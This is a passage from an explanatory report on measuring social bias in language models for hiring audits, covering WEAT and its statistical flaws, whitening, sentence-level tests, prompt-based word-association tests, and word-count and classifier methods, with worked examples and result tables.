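If every score in the religion example were ten times smaller, the gap would be 0.006 and the standard deviation 0.0034, so *d* would still be 1.77. The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups separate, so it can be large even when the gap between them is tiny.

To deal with this, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, proposed reporting three levels of detail. Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size. Level 2 gives each target group its own effect size, which measures whether that group alone is closer to A or to B. Level 3 gives the four average similarities and their spreads. They applied the test to the ten original WEAT results, five of which appear here.

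| Targets (X / Y) and attributes (A / B) | *d* | X with A | X with B | Y with A | Y with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| European American / African American names, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Men's / women's names, career / family | 1.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Maths / arts, male / female | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
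| Young / old people's names, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The result for maths and arts is based on differences of 0.01, while the individual similarities have standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.09. In the age test, both sets of names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, so the result does not mean that old people's names are close to unpleasant words. The largest effect, for careers and families, comes mainly from the link between women's names and family words. Men's names have no significant link to either career or family words.

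*d* can be zero even when there are associations, for example when two groups are equally close to "dishonest". Levels 2 and 3 would reveal this. Scores can also cancel within a group, because two names at 0.10 and −0.10 have the same average as two names at zero. Level 2 would miss that, so plotting every name's score is useful.

The sign of *d* can be just as misleading. When Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds both images and text, images of White people were closer to pleasant words than images of Black people were (*d* = 1.05). Placing the words in a prompt reversed the sign (*d* = −1.20). But at Level 2, both groups of images were closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones, with and without the prompt.

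**One-word sets force the maximum.** Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that if each target set has one word, *d* must be 2 or −2 unless the two scores are identical. This is because *d* is the difference between the scores divided by their standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the distance between them. No two sets of equal size can give a *d* of larger magnitude.

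The choice of attribute words then determines the direction of the result. In their demonstration, "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", and more female when they were "woman" and "man". The *p*-value was zero both times because the calculation left out the real division, as above. Two words can be divided in only two ways, so *p* can't properly be lower than 1/2. Wolfe and colleagues require at least eight words in each set.

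**Common words and rare words are not comparable.** Ethayarajh and colleagues found a second flaw, which using larger word sets does not fix. In GloVe and in word2vec, another early kind of fixed embedding, a word's frequency affects the length of its arrow, and cosine similarity divides by the lengths of both words' arrows. Suppose a neutral word has an arrow of length 3 and the same raw product, 6, with two attribute words whose arrows have lengths 3 and 4. Its similarities are 6 ÷ (3 × 3) = 0.67 and 6 ÷ (3 × 4) = 0.50, so WEAT would record an association that the training text does not contain. "Man" and "woman" are about equally common, which limits this error in tests of gender bias. "Church" and "mosque" may well differ in frequency in English text, so researchers testing for religious bias should check how common their words are.

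The proposed replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA), takes word pairs such as "man" and "woman", subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair, and finds the main direction these differences share. It then measures how far a word's vector extends along that direction. RIPA does not divide by the length of the word's vector or by the spread of the scores, so a small association stays small. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived it for fixed embeddings such as GloVe, and their proof does not apply to models that embed whole passages.

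Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, objected that WEAT averages each name's similarities to the attribute words and then treats the average as an exact measurement. They generated artificial data from a null model, with no bias of the intended kind, and got results similar to published ones. They proposed instead a hierarchical Bayesian model, which keeps every individual similarity and estimates a range of plausible values for each word and each group. When they applied it to word lists for religion, gender and race, the results were more complicated than a single number can show. An investigator who wants to keep WEAT can at least publish the spreads at Level 3.

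### Crowded embeddings and whitening

Cosine similarity works best when embeddings point in all directions, but in many language models they cluster in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.997 between 2,000 random embeddings from GPT-2, so almost any two texts would look nearly identical by this measure.

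Whitening is a correction that spreads the embeddings out. Two embeddings at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first number. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Whitening subtracts the average in this way, then stretches or shrinks the space until the embeddings vary equally in every direction. Ono and colleagues estimated the average and the stretching from up to 100,000 reference samples per model. They chose a version of whitening that moves the embeddings as little as possible.

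They ran the ten original tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 stopped being significant after whitening and 10 became significant. Eight of the 12 that lost significance came from the tests of race. An uncorrected score can therefore be too high or too low. In GPT-2, weapons were closer than musical instruments to pleasant words before whitening (−0.87). Afterwards, musical instruments were closer (1.05), as they are for people.

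The case for whitening is strong for badly crowded models but weaker for passages. In GPT-2, whitening raised the correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings of how related two words are from 0.26 to 0.62. Two of the seven models had extra training to place similar sentences close together, so they are more like the embedding models an auditor would use on summaries. Whitening made both slightly worse on a benchmark of sentence similarity, with one falling from 0.840 to 0.786. Most of the models used Wikipedia sentences as reference samples, and résumé summaries may vary in different directions. Ono and colleagues advise reporting scores with and without whitening, which is sensible until someone tests the method on screening text.

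### Sentences and contexts

Current models embed each word in its context, so testing a name such as "Fatima" requires a sentence around it. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which places each word in simple templates such as "This is Katie" and "Adam is there", then applies the WEAT formulas to the sentence embeddings. This assumes that the templates add no meaning of their own and that the model's embeddings of the sentences for one group form a coherent set.

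The results cast doubt on both assumptions. A model's association of men with maths rather than arts should be similar to its association of men with science. For GPT, OpenAI's first language model, the sentence tests gave a *p*-value of 0.89 for maths and a very different one for science. The results for BERT, an early Google model, were also inconsistent across these two tests.

One part of the study resembled workplace evaluation. Psychologists had found that people see a woman who clearly succeeds in a male-dominated job as less likeable, and one whose success is ambiguous as less competent. May and colleagues put names into sentences such as "[name] is an engineer with superior technical skills" and measured how close the sentences were to words for likeability or competence. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant associations in these sentences, although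 some models did link women with incompetence in the plain templates. The added context did not make the test more sensitive and may have obscured the effect of the name. They concluded that SEAT can detect bias but cannot establish its absence.

The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan introduced in 2021, measures how a word's associations vary with context. It samples real sentences containing each test word, calculates an effect size from the words' embeddings in those sentences, and repeats this with other sentences. This gives a distribution of effect sizes, which a random-effects model combines into an average. A wide distribution around zero would mean that the association favours one group in some contexts and the other group in others, much like symmetric instability. The sampled sentences need to resemble the contexts that matter, so a hiring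 audit would need to draw them from résumés and summaries rather than social media.

### Training embeddings on the generated text

All the tests so far measure what a model has learned about words, but an audit of screening text must examine the text the model writes. Outsiders also often can't see a commercial model's internal embeddings, so some researchers turn the test into a prompt instead. There are three main ways to apply WEAT to the generated text.

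One way to apply a word-association test to generated text is to train new word embeddings on it, so that words the model uses in similar ways lie close together. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) did this in *BhashaKritika* while building a large collection of generated text in ten Indian languages for training other models. They generated Hindi text in seven styles and calculated effect sizes from a million samples of each. A positive effect size means that words for Muslims lie closer to negative words than words for Hindus do, or that words for marginalised castes lie closer to unpleasant words than words for upper castes do.

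| Style of text | Religion | Caste |
|---|---|---|
| WikiHow-style instructions | 1.73 | 0.56 |
| Blog post | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Textbook | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| Reddit post | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Story | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Translation | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Written in the voice of an invented person | 0.67 | 1.09 |

All the effects are in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance, but their sizes should be interpreted cautiously. Some words in the caste test directly name a caste position, including the Hindi for "untouchable", "of low caste" and "backward caste". These words would lie near the names of marginalised castes in any accurate text, so part of the caste effect is true by definition. The religion test includes the word for "holy" twice among its positive words, so that word counts double. Some individual words also depart from the overall pattern. In one set of textbook-style text, "peaceful"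 was more closely associated with Islam and "aggressive" slightly more with Hinduism.

The model wrote much of this text from web documents, so the generated text can be compared with its source. For religion, the effect was 1.43 in the web documents and 1.14 in the generated textbook text. For caste, it fell from 1.11 to 0.71. Manoj and colleagues conclude that generation reduced the bias. They also replaced about 20 stereotyped examples per word with reversed ones, and the religion score then fell from 1.34 to 1.29. This is weak evidence that the replacement worked, because their three baseline scores for religion in generated textbook text were 1.14, 1.30 and 1.34, a range of 0.20, which is four times the drop.

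This method needs a lot of text. Even with 840 billion words, Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they were too rare. An audit with a few thousand summaries would probably give unstable embeddings for most names, although nobody in these studies measured how much text is enough.

### Applying fixed embeddings to distinctive words

The second way suits a small collection. The investigator finds the words most typical of each group's passages and looks up their embeddings in an existing set such as GloVe. Huang used this method on the teacher evaluations. GPT-4 had written 30 of them for each gender in each of six subjects. For every adjective, Huang calculated an odds ratio, which compares how often it appears in evaluations of men and of women. The target sets for each subject were the ten most male and ten most female adjectives by this ratio. One test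 used men's and women's names as the attributes, and a second used career and family words.

| Subject | Men's / women's names | Career / family words |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.047 | 0.187 |
| Psychology | 0.589 | 0.546 |
| Economics | 0.525 | −0.151 |
| Foreign languages | 0.414 | −0.452 |
| Engineering | 0.045 | −0.181 |
| Education | −0.224 | −0.407 |

A positive number in the first column means that the adjectives typical of men's evaluations were closer to men's names, and in the second column it means that they were closer to career words. Huang's formula gives the summed test statistic without dividing it by the standard deviation, so these numbers are not comparable with the effect sizes of other studies.

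The two columns often disagree, perhaps because some adjectives made the lists by chance. "Remarkable" was typical of men in computer science but of women in economics and psychology, and "exemplary" was typical of men in engineering but of women in economics. There will always be ten "most male" adjectives, even if GPT-4 describes men and women identically, and with 30 evaluations a handful of uses can put a word on the list.

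The ordinary permutation test doesn't correct for the investigator's selection of adjectives, because it shuffles them only after the selection. A safer procedure would shuffle the gender labels of whole evaluations and repeat the selection after each shuffle. The investigator could also choose the adjectives from half the evaluations and count how often they recur in the other half.

Even a sound result is only indirect evidence of how GPT-4 treats the groups. GloVe represents how people on the web used "admirable" or "supportive", so the score combines GPT-4's choice of words with the web's associations for them. The score can help interpret a difference in vocabulary that the investigator has already established, but the difference itself is better evidence.

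### Embedding whole passages

The third way gives each passage a single embedding and treats it as a target "word". Kitahara and Yamaguchi, researchers at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, applied this to job advertisements in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (September 2026). A model drafted 40 advertisements, which the researchers edited. Twenty used agentic words such as "competitive", and twenty used communal words such as "supportive". The attribute words were eight male and eight female terms, including "he", "she", "son" and "daughter".

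The researchers embedded the titles and the full descriptions separately, using two embedding models. In all four combinations, the agentic advertisements were closer to the male words, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45.

Six small chat models also acted as recruiters and rated how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate, on a scale from 1 to 10. For women, the average rating was 7.53 with communal advertisements and 6.72 with agentic ones. For men, the difference was smaller and not significant. The gap for women was still 0.69 points when the models saw only the descriptions, but there was no significant gap when they saw only the titles. Yet the titles had embedding effect sizes of 1.42 and 1.45, at least as large as those of the descriptions. A strong association in an embedding did not guarantee a change in the recommendation. Researchers often face this difficulty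 when they try to predict bias in use from embedding scores.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi point out that the embeddings and the ratings came from different models, so one can't directly explain the other. The embedding models may also have separated the agentic and communal titles by occupation as much as by tone, since the agentic titles included "Regional Director" and the communal ones "Patient Care Coordinator".

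A test of screening text would reverse the roles, using the passages about each group as the targets and qualities such as leadership and support as the attributes.

### Comparing how alike the passages are

Passage embeddings also allow a test without attribute words. The investigator calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of passages about members of one group, takes the average, and compares it with the average for another group. A higher average means the model describes the group's members more uniformly.

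In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had ChatGPT write texts about people of different ethnic groups and genders, then measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another. The texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than those about White Americans. Texts about women were also slightly more alike than texts about men.

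In hiring, this kind of bias would make it harder for an applicant to stand out from others of the same group, even if every summary were favourable. WEAT could miss it entirely, because two groups can have the same average score even when one is much more varied. Comparing the groups requires matched sets of summaries, because summaries of ten accountants will resemble one another more than those of ten people in different jobs. Names also need to be removed, or a group with a narrower range of names may look more uniform for that reason alone.

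### How length and topic affect a passage's score

None of these studies varied passage length while holding everything else constant. What follows is therefore inferred from arithmetic that treats embeddings as averages, and real embedding models are more complicated than that.

If a passage's score is roughly the average of its sentences' scores, changing only the closing sentence moves the score less in a longer passage. The effect size shrinks too, because the other sentences describe different careers, which vary the scores for reasons unrelated to the candidate's name. If those sentences were the same for every candidate, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor as the change in score, and the effect size would stay the same.

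In the invented example below, the score is the passage's closeness to words for leadership minus its closeness to words for support.

| Résumé | Under a Christian name | Under a Muslim name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales director | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Accountant | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Librarian | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Nurse | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Every candidate scores 0.02 lower with the Muslim name. WEAT divides that gap by the standard deviation of all eight scores, 0.112, which gives an effect size of only 0.18. Its permutation test shuffles scores across résumés, mixing directors with nurses, and gives a *p*-value of 0.39. If the investigator swaps names only within each résumé, there are 16 possible arrangements. Only the original produces a gap this large, so the *p*-value is 1/16, the lowest possible with four résumés. The analysis of matched sets should therefore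 preserve the matching, which the standard WEAT formulas ignore.

In the recruitment study, the effect size with one of the embedding models fell from 1.42 for titles to 1.01 for full descriptions. This drop may reflect dilution, but the descriptions differed from the titles in content as well as length, so other explanations are possible.

Other features of a passage could create a difference where the evaluation is the same:

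- **The identity cue itself.** A summary that contains "she" or "Fatima" will have a slightly different embedding for that reason alone. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral placeholders before embedding removes the most obvious part of this.
- **Unequal length.** If the model writes more about one group, the passages may differ in their embeddings because they are longer. The investigator should report the lengths and repeat the test on passages of similar length.
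- **Cut-offs.** Embedding models accept a limited amount of text, and some software silently drops the rest. In a long reference letter, the lost part may be the recommendation.
- **Single words as attributes.** The embedding of "leadership" on its own may not be a good point of comparison for a paragraph. Short evaluative sentences, such as "She is ready to lead a department", are closer in form to the text under test, though SEAT's inconsistent results are a warning that their wording matters.

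For a four-sentence summary, the simplest precaution is to mask the name, embed the evaluative sentence separately, and compare it with the evaluative sentence in the other summary of the same résumé. A reference letter can't be divided so easily, because praise and fact often share a sentence. For letters, the investigator can score each sentence and examine the largest differences between the matched letters, rather than relying on one embedding for the whole letter.

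## Word-association tests given to a model as prompts

WEAT needs a model's embeddings, which are private for most commercial models. Embeddings may also be a poor guide to what a chat model writes, because developers train chat models further to avoid stereotyped answers. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns the test into a prompt, the LLM Word Association Test, which anyone who can send a model a message can run.

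### How the prompt test works

The investigator gives the model a shuffled list of words and two labels, one for each group, and asks it to write one of the labels after each word. In the test for Islam, one label comes from "Jesus", "Christian", "gospel" and "church", and the other from "Muhammad", "Muslim", "Koran" and "mosque". Half the words in the list are positive ("wonderful", "best", "superb", "excellent") and half are negative ("terrible", "awful", "worst", "horrible").

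With the labels "Muslim" and "Christian", the score is:

bias = (negative words given to Muslim ÷ all words given to Muslim) + (positive words given to Christian ÷ all words given to Christian) − 1

The score is 1 if the model assigns all the negative words to "Muslim" and all the positive ones to "Christian", and −1 if it does the reverse. The reference standard is zero, meaning no association in either direction.

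Suppose a model writes "Muslim" after "terrible" and "awful", and "Christian" after the other six words. Both words paired with "Muslim" are negative, and four of the six paired with "Christian" are positive, so the score is 2/2 + 4/6 − 1 = 0.67.

In their own worked example, Bai and colleagues instead divide by the number of words of each kind. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) does the same. This version gives 2/4 + 4/4 − 1 = 0.50 for the same answers, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

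A single answer is weak evidence of bias, because under the second version of the score, a model that tossed a coin for each of the eight words would score 0.5 or more about one time in seven. Bai and colleagues ran each test 50 times.

### Results on eight models

The tests covered two OpenAI models, two Anthropic models and four open models based on Llama, and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 had already done well on tests that look for bias openly. It chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time when a question about two people lacked the information needed to answer it. But when it had to pair words with "black" or "white", it assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant words to "white".

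The models showed the strongest bias on race, followed by gender, health and religion. The average score was 0.20 for Islam, 0.13 for Judaism and 0.05 for Buddhism. The article counts 19 of the 21 stereotypes as biased, but the tables in the supplement by Bai and colleagues mark 15 to 17, depending on the prompt's wording.

The racial result depends heavily on the labels. GPT-4 scored 0.998 with "black" and "white" but −0.003 with surnames. The surnames for Black people included Johnson and Carter, which many White Americans share, so they may not have signalled race to GPT-4. "Black" and "white" are also colours with old associations of their own, which could inflate the first score. *Aligned but Blind* (2025), a study of Llama 3, addressed this ambiguity by adding some prompts that made clear the words meant colours and others that used names such as DeShawn and Jake.

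### Choosing between two people

Bai and colleagues added the LLM Relative Decision Test to find out whether such associations affect a model's choices. The model writes short profiles of two people from different groups, then decides which person gets which role. The score is the share of choices that fit the stereotype, so 0.5 means no bias. In the hiring version, the models gave the lower-status job to the applicant marked as Arab or Muslim about 75 per cent of the time.

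The model invents the profiles, so bias may enter before it makes a choice. In one published example, the model recommended Martinez for a cleaning job because of his flexible schedule and eye for detail, and Fraser for an advisory job because of his financial background. The recommendations are reasonable given those profiles. The stereotype is in the profiles, which are the part of the study most like screening text, but the researchers scored only the choices for stereotyping.

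They then had GPT-4 do both tests in a single prompt, which gave 617 usable cases. Each additional point on the word score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped choice by 2.68. According to their regression, the probability was about 61 per cent at a word score of 0 and 81 per cent at a score of 1. The correlation between the two tests was 0.35 for individual prompts and 0.65 for averages by stereotype. WEAT scores from an OpenAI embedding model correlated less strongly with the choices, at 0.19 and 0.47 respectively.

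The design probably makes the word score look more predictive than it would be in practice. Many of the decisions reused words from the pairing test, and GPT-4's own pairings were in its context when it made them. A model that has just paired "wedding" with Julia may give her the wedding workshop to match its earlier answer.

GPT-4 showed less bias when it judged one person at a time, answering yes or no, than when it chose between two people. It could approve both Ben and Julia to lead a management workshop, whereas a comparison forced it to pick one. The separate judgements still showed some bias. On a scale where 1 means always answering yes, GPT-4 scored 0.85 for giving unfavourable roles to members of marginalised groups and 0.59 for giving them to other people.

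Comparisons are better at exposing weak preferences, but they can also create false ones, as Chen and Xiao found when they did not allow ties between résumés. The right format for an audit depends on whether the tool compares applicants, as a ranking tool does, or describes them one at a time, as a summary tool usually does.

### Wording, order and refusals

Small changes to the prompt can change the score considerably. The supplement gives results for the Islam test under the original instruction, two rewordings of it, and a version with synonyms for the listed words.

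| Version | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| First rewording | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Second rewording | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Synonyms | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The rewordings were trivial, such as "assign one of" instead of "pick a word". All twelve scores are positive, so the direction of the bias is fairly certain, but Sonnet's score could be 0.16 or 0.55 depending on the wording. Using synonyms changed GPT-4's score for linking men with careers and women with family even more, from 0.76 to 0.17.

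Very different behaviours can also produce an average near zero. With the original instruction, GPT-4 divided the pleasant and unpleasant words evenly between Black and White surnames in nearly every run. With the first rewording, its average was still close to zero (−0.05), but the confidence interval ran from −0.31 to 0.22. For an interval that wide over 50 runs, most individual scores must have been close to 1 or −1, which means GPT-4 was giving the pleasant words to one surname and the unpleasant words to the other. Which group got the unpleasant words varied from run to run. Investigators should therefore plot the scores of individual runs.

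The order of the labels matters too. A model that pairs positive words with the first label will seem biased against whichever group comes second, while picking the first label for positive and negative words alike does not create a bias score. Bai and colleagues randomised the order of both the labels and the words.

Refusals can leave a score based on very few answers. The article reports that models refused 20 per cent of the decision tests and none of the word tests. However, the supplement's word-test tables have gaps where a model refused, and the smallest Llama 2 model has no score for Islam in three of the four versions. On the decision test for Islam, the same model scored 0.75 with a confidence interval from 0.26 to 1.24. Those figures are consistent with four answers out of a possible 50. The number of refusals should appear beside every score.

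### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study. They compared answers with and without reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it responds.

| Model | All 15, no reasoning | All 15, reasoning | Islam, no reasoning | Islam, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
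| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.83 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Reasoning sharply reduced the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The OpenAI comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. The Llama result provides little evidence about reasoning because the prompt included instructions to think step by step but also to include no additional text. Gemini's change on Islam was not statistically significant.

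Reasoning had no detectable effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "restore" and pleasant words. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring out values that developers trained into the models. They also warn that the models may have become better at this test while remaining biased in other ways. An audit should use the same reasoning setting as the hiring tool. Otherwise, it may measure a bias the tool does not have or miss a real one.

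Two other studies also found stereotyped word pairings, though neither tested the effect of reasoning. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, had seven models assign words to names typical of people with and without a migration background. Half the words were Standard Dutch and half were Straattaal, a street variety of Dutch that borrows from migrants' languages. A score of 1 meant all the Straattaal words went to the migrant names and all the Standard Dutch words to the others. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05.

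All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ so much that a newer model may not score as they did.

### Comparing a model's free associations with people's

Bai and colleagues caution against comparing their scores with people's results on the Implicit Association Test, which measures reaction times. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) allows a direct comparison by using the same task for people and models. It uses an existing collection of free associations, in which people gave the first three words that came to mind for each of about 12,000 cues, and a matching collection of answers from Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku. Each cue had 100 repetitions.

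The researchers built one network for people and one for each model, with every word as a point. A line joins each cue to each of its responses, weighted by the number of times that response occurred. To measure what "Muslim" evokes, the researchers placed activation on that word and let it spread. At every step, a word keeps half its activation and passes the rest along its lines in proportion to their weights. For example, if "Muslim" starts with 100 units and its only lines go to "mosque" and "prayer", with weights of 30 and 20, it keeps 50 units and passes 30 to "mosque" and 20 to "prayer". After a fixed number of steps, each word's activation is the strength of its association with "Muslim".

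The researchers then used human ratings to check whether the activation reached mostly pleasant or unpleasant words. In the human network, "Christian" and "Buddhist" had more positive associations, while "Muslim" and "atheist" had more negative ones. All three models had relatively positive associations with "Muslim", and in Mistral and Llama 3 these were more positive than those with "Christian". Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for bias in training.

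This differs from the negative bias that Bai and colleagues found for Islam, but the models and tasks were different, and free association does not force a choice between Muslims and Christians. The network method also has weaknesses. In a test of feelings about political parties, two standard ways of scaling the activations gave different results, and the researchers chose the one that better fitted a theory of emotion. The human answers came mostly from native English speakers. It is also unknown how well the networks predict decisions such as hiring.

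### From paired words to written passages

A high score on the pairing test might mean that the model has learned a stereotype, is following an odd instruction, or has a bias that also affects its prose. Only the third would affect a reference letter.

The Straattaal result at least partly reflects knowledge, because linguists have documented the variety's association with migrant communities. Models with higher pairing scores also tended to state the association when asked to rate it directly (a correlation of 0.58), so for this topic the pairing test was not revealing something that direct rating missed. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that the test may be better described as indirect than as implicit, because it doesn't establish that the response is automatic.

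A model may sort the words to comply with the prompt, which offers no way to say that a word fits both groups or neither. Compliance could explain why it sorts the words at all, but not why the same group keeps getting the negative ones. GPT-4's erratic sorting of surnames shows that a model can separate pleasant from unpleasant words without consistently favouring a group. Adding "neither" as an answer would show how much of the score depends on the forced choice. Another check is to use two labels from the same group, such as two Christian names, because a consistent preference between them could not reflect religion.

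To test directly whether the word score reflects a disposition to apply stereotypes, researchers can have the model write summaries for matched sets of candidates in separate conversations that don't include its earlier pairings. If the score reflects such a disposition, stereotypes with higher scores should produce larger gaps in evaluative framing, in the same direction as the pairings. If the pairings are consistent but the summaries don't differ, the model has probably learned the stereotype without applying it to candidates.

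An experiment that changes the word score would be stronger evidence. When Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat people of all groups equally, its average word score fell from 0.40 to 0.24. An investigator could add the same instruction to a summary tool and see whether the gap between matched summaries also shrinks. If it did not, a lower word score would not show that the tool is fairer.

None of these studies compared word scores with full passages about matched candidates. Lum and colleagues found poor agreement between brief tests and longer writing, which is a reason not to assume a connection. For now, the pairing test is most useful in an audit for helping to choose which groups and qualities to examine. If a model repeatedly pairs "Muslim" with words for unreliability, for example, the investigator should check how its summaries describe the reliability of Muslim and Christian candidates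 with the same record.

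## Scoring passages with word counts and trained classifiers

Pairing tests can suggest which groups and qualities to examine, but an audit has to score the text a model writes about candidates. The simplest tools for this count words, and more complex ones are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. Each tool misses some differences, so the choice of tool partly determines what an audit can find.

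### Counting associations with DivDist

DivDist, the framework that measures bias as distance from a reference standard, uses counts when applied to text. The investigator writes a list of words for a concept, such as leadership, and another list for each group. Bommasani and Liang consider only three-sentence spans that contain a concept word, and they count a span towards a group if it contains a word from that group's list and none from any other group's.

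If *s*ⱼ is the number of spans for group *j*, the group's share is

*p*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ)

and the bias score adds up the gaps between these shares and the reference shares *r*ⱼ:

bias = |*p*₁ − *r*₁| + |*p*₂ − *r*₂| + … + |*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ|

Suppose leadership words appear in six spans about Christians, two about Muslims and two about Jews.

| | Christian | Muslim | Jewish | Distance from observed shares |
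|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Shares in the applicant pool | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The same ten spans look heavily biased by one standard and mildly biased by the other. The score doesn't show which group the text favours, so the shares should appear beside it. Its maximum also depends on the number of groups. With equal shares as the standard, it is 1 for two groups and 1.33 for three. Ten spans are also too few to support a conclusion, because if each span were equally likely to concern any of the three religions, chance alone would produce a distance of 0.53 or more about a quarter of the time.

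In a trial on Wikipedia, leaving out spans that mention several groups made the counts more precise and caused few associations to be missed. The rule suits encyclopaedia articles better than screening text, which seldom contains a word like "Muslim". In a matched set, however, the auditor knows which version of the file produced each summary, and can count the summaries of each version that contain a leadership word and put those counts into the same formula. The auditor also needs to report the raw rates, because 6, 2 and 2 summaries out of 100 give the same score as 60, 20 and 20.

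A word count depends on its word lists. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, had GPT-4.1 propose words for five religions and checked them by hand. They removed "monk" as ambiguous and "European" as only associated with Christianity. In a 50-million-token sample of web, news and Wikipedia text, they counted 16,725 occurrences of words for Christianity, 5,416 for Islam and 377 for Buddhism. These totals measure how often the text mentions each religion, but not how it describes its followers.

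Counting words also ignores grammar. "Has yet to show leadership" counts as leadership, while "took over the failing branch and rebuilt it" doesn't unless one of its words is on the leadership word list.

### Comparing distinctive words

An investigator can look for words that appear more often in text about one group, without choosing the words in advance. A word's odds are its number of occurrences divided by the number of all other words. If "warm" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words about women and 10 times in 10,000 words about men, the odds ratio is about 3. Its natural logarithm, the log-odds ratio, is 1.1, and would be −1.1 if the two counts were swapped.

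This method handles rare words poorly, because a word that occurs once for women and never for men has an infinite odds ratio. A weighted version pulls the estimates for rare words towards their frequency in a background text, then divides the log-odds ratio by its uncertainty. The result is a *z*-score, and values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

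*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) applied this version to personas written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" produced 2,700 personas for 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. The researchers compared each group with an unmarked default, which was White for ethnicity and male for gender. Words such as "petite" and "delicate" distinguished the descriptions of Asian women, and "strength" and "resilience" distinguished those of Black women. The models' descriptions also contained more racial stereotypes than human responses to the same prompts. But the prompts specified little besides identity, so the results don't show whether the same words would appear in a summary of an accountant's résumé.

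*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan et al., 2023) came closer to screening by studying reference letters. ChatGPT wrote about 6,000 letters from biographies in male and female versions. By odds ratio, "expert" and "integrity" were among the nouns most typical of men's letters, and "beauty" and "delight" were among those most typical of women's. "Warm" and "emotional" were typical adjectives for women. But a top-ten list can split near-synonyms by accident, and here "adaptation" appeared on the men's list while "adaptability" appeared on the women's.

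Both studies used models that developers have since replaced. In a later experiment by Keita and colleagues, most of the gendered wording in the rationales came from the résumés. An odds ratio can't separate a model's own stereotypes from wording it has copied, so the comparison means little unless the inputs match.

A trained classifier can look for differences between groups without a word list, by predicting the group from the passage. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, tried this on 8,992 human-written letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology programme. They masked the names and changed male terms such as "he" and "father" to female ones. They then trained three language models to predict the applicant's gender, with accuracy of up to 68 per cent.

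A program that always answered "male" would do slightly better than that, because 69 per cent of the letters were for men. The researchers therefore put more weight on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two genders. Always answering "male" would score only 0.41 on that measure. They conclude that the models still predicted gender better than chance, even with the most revealing words removed.

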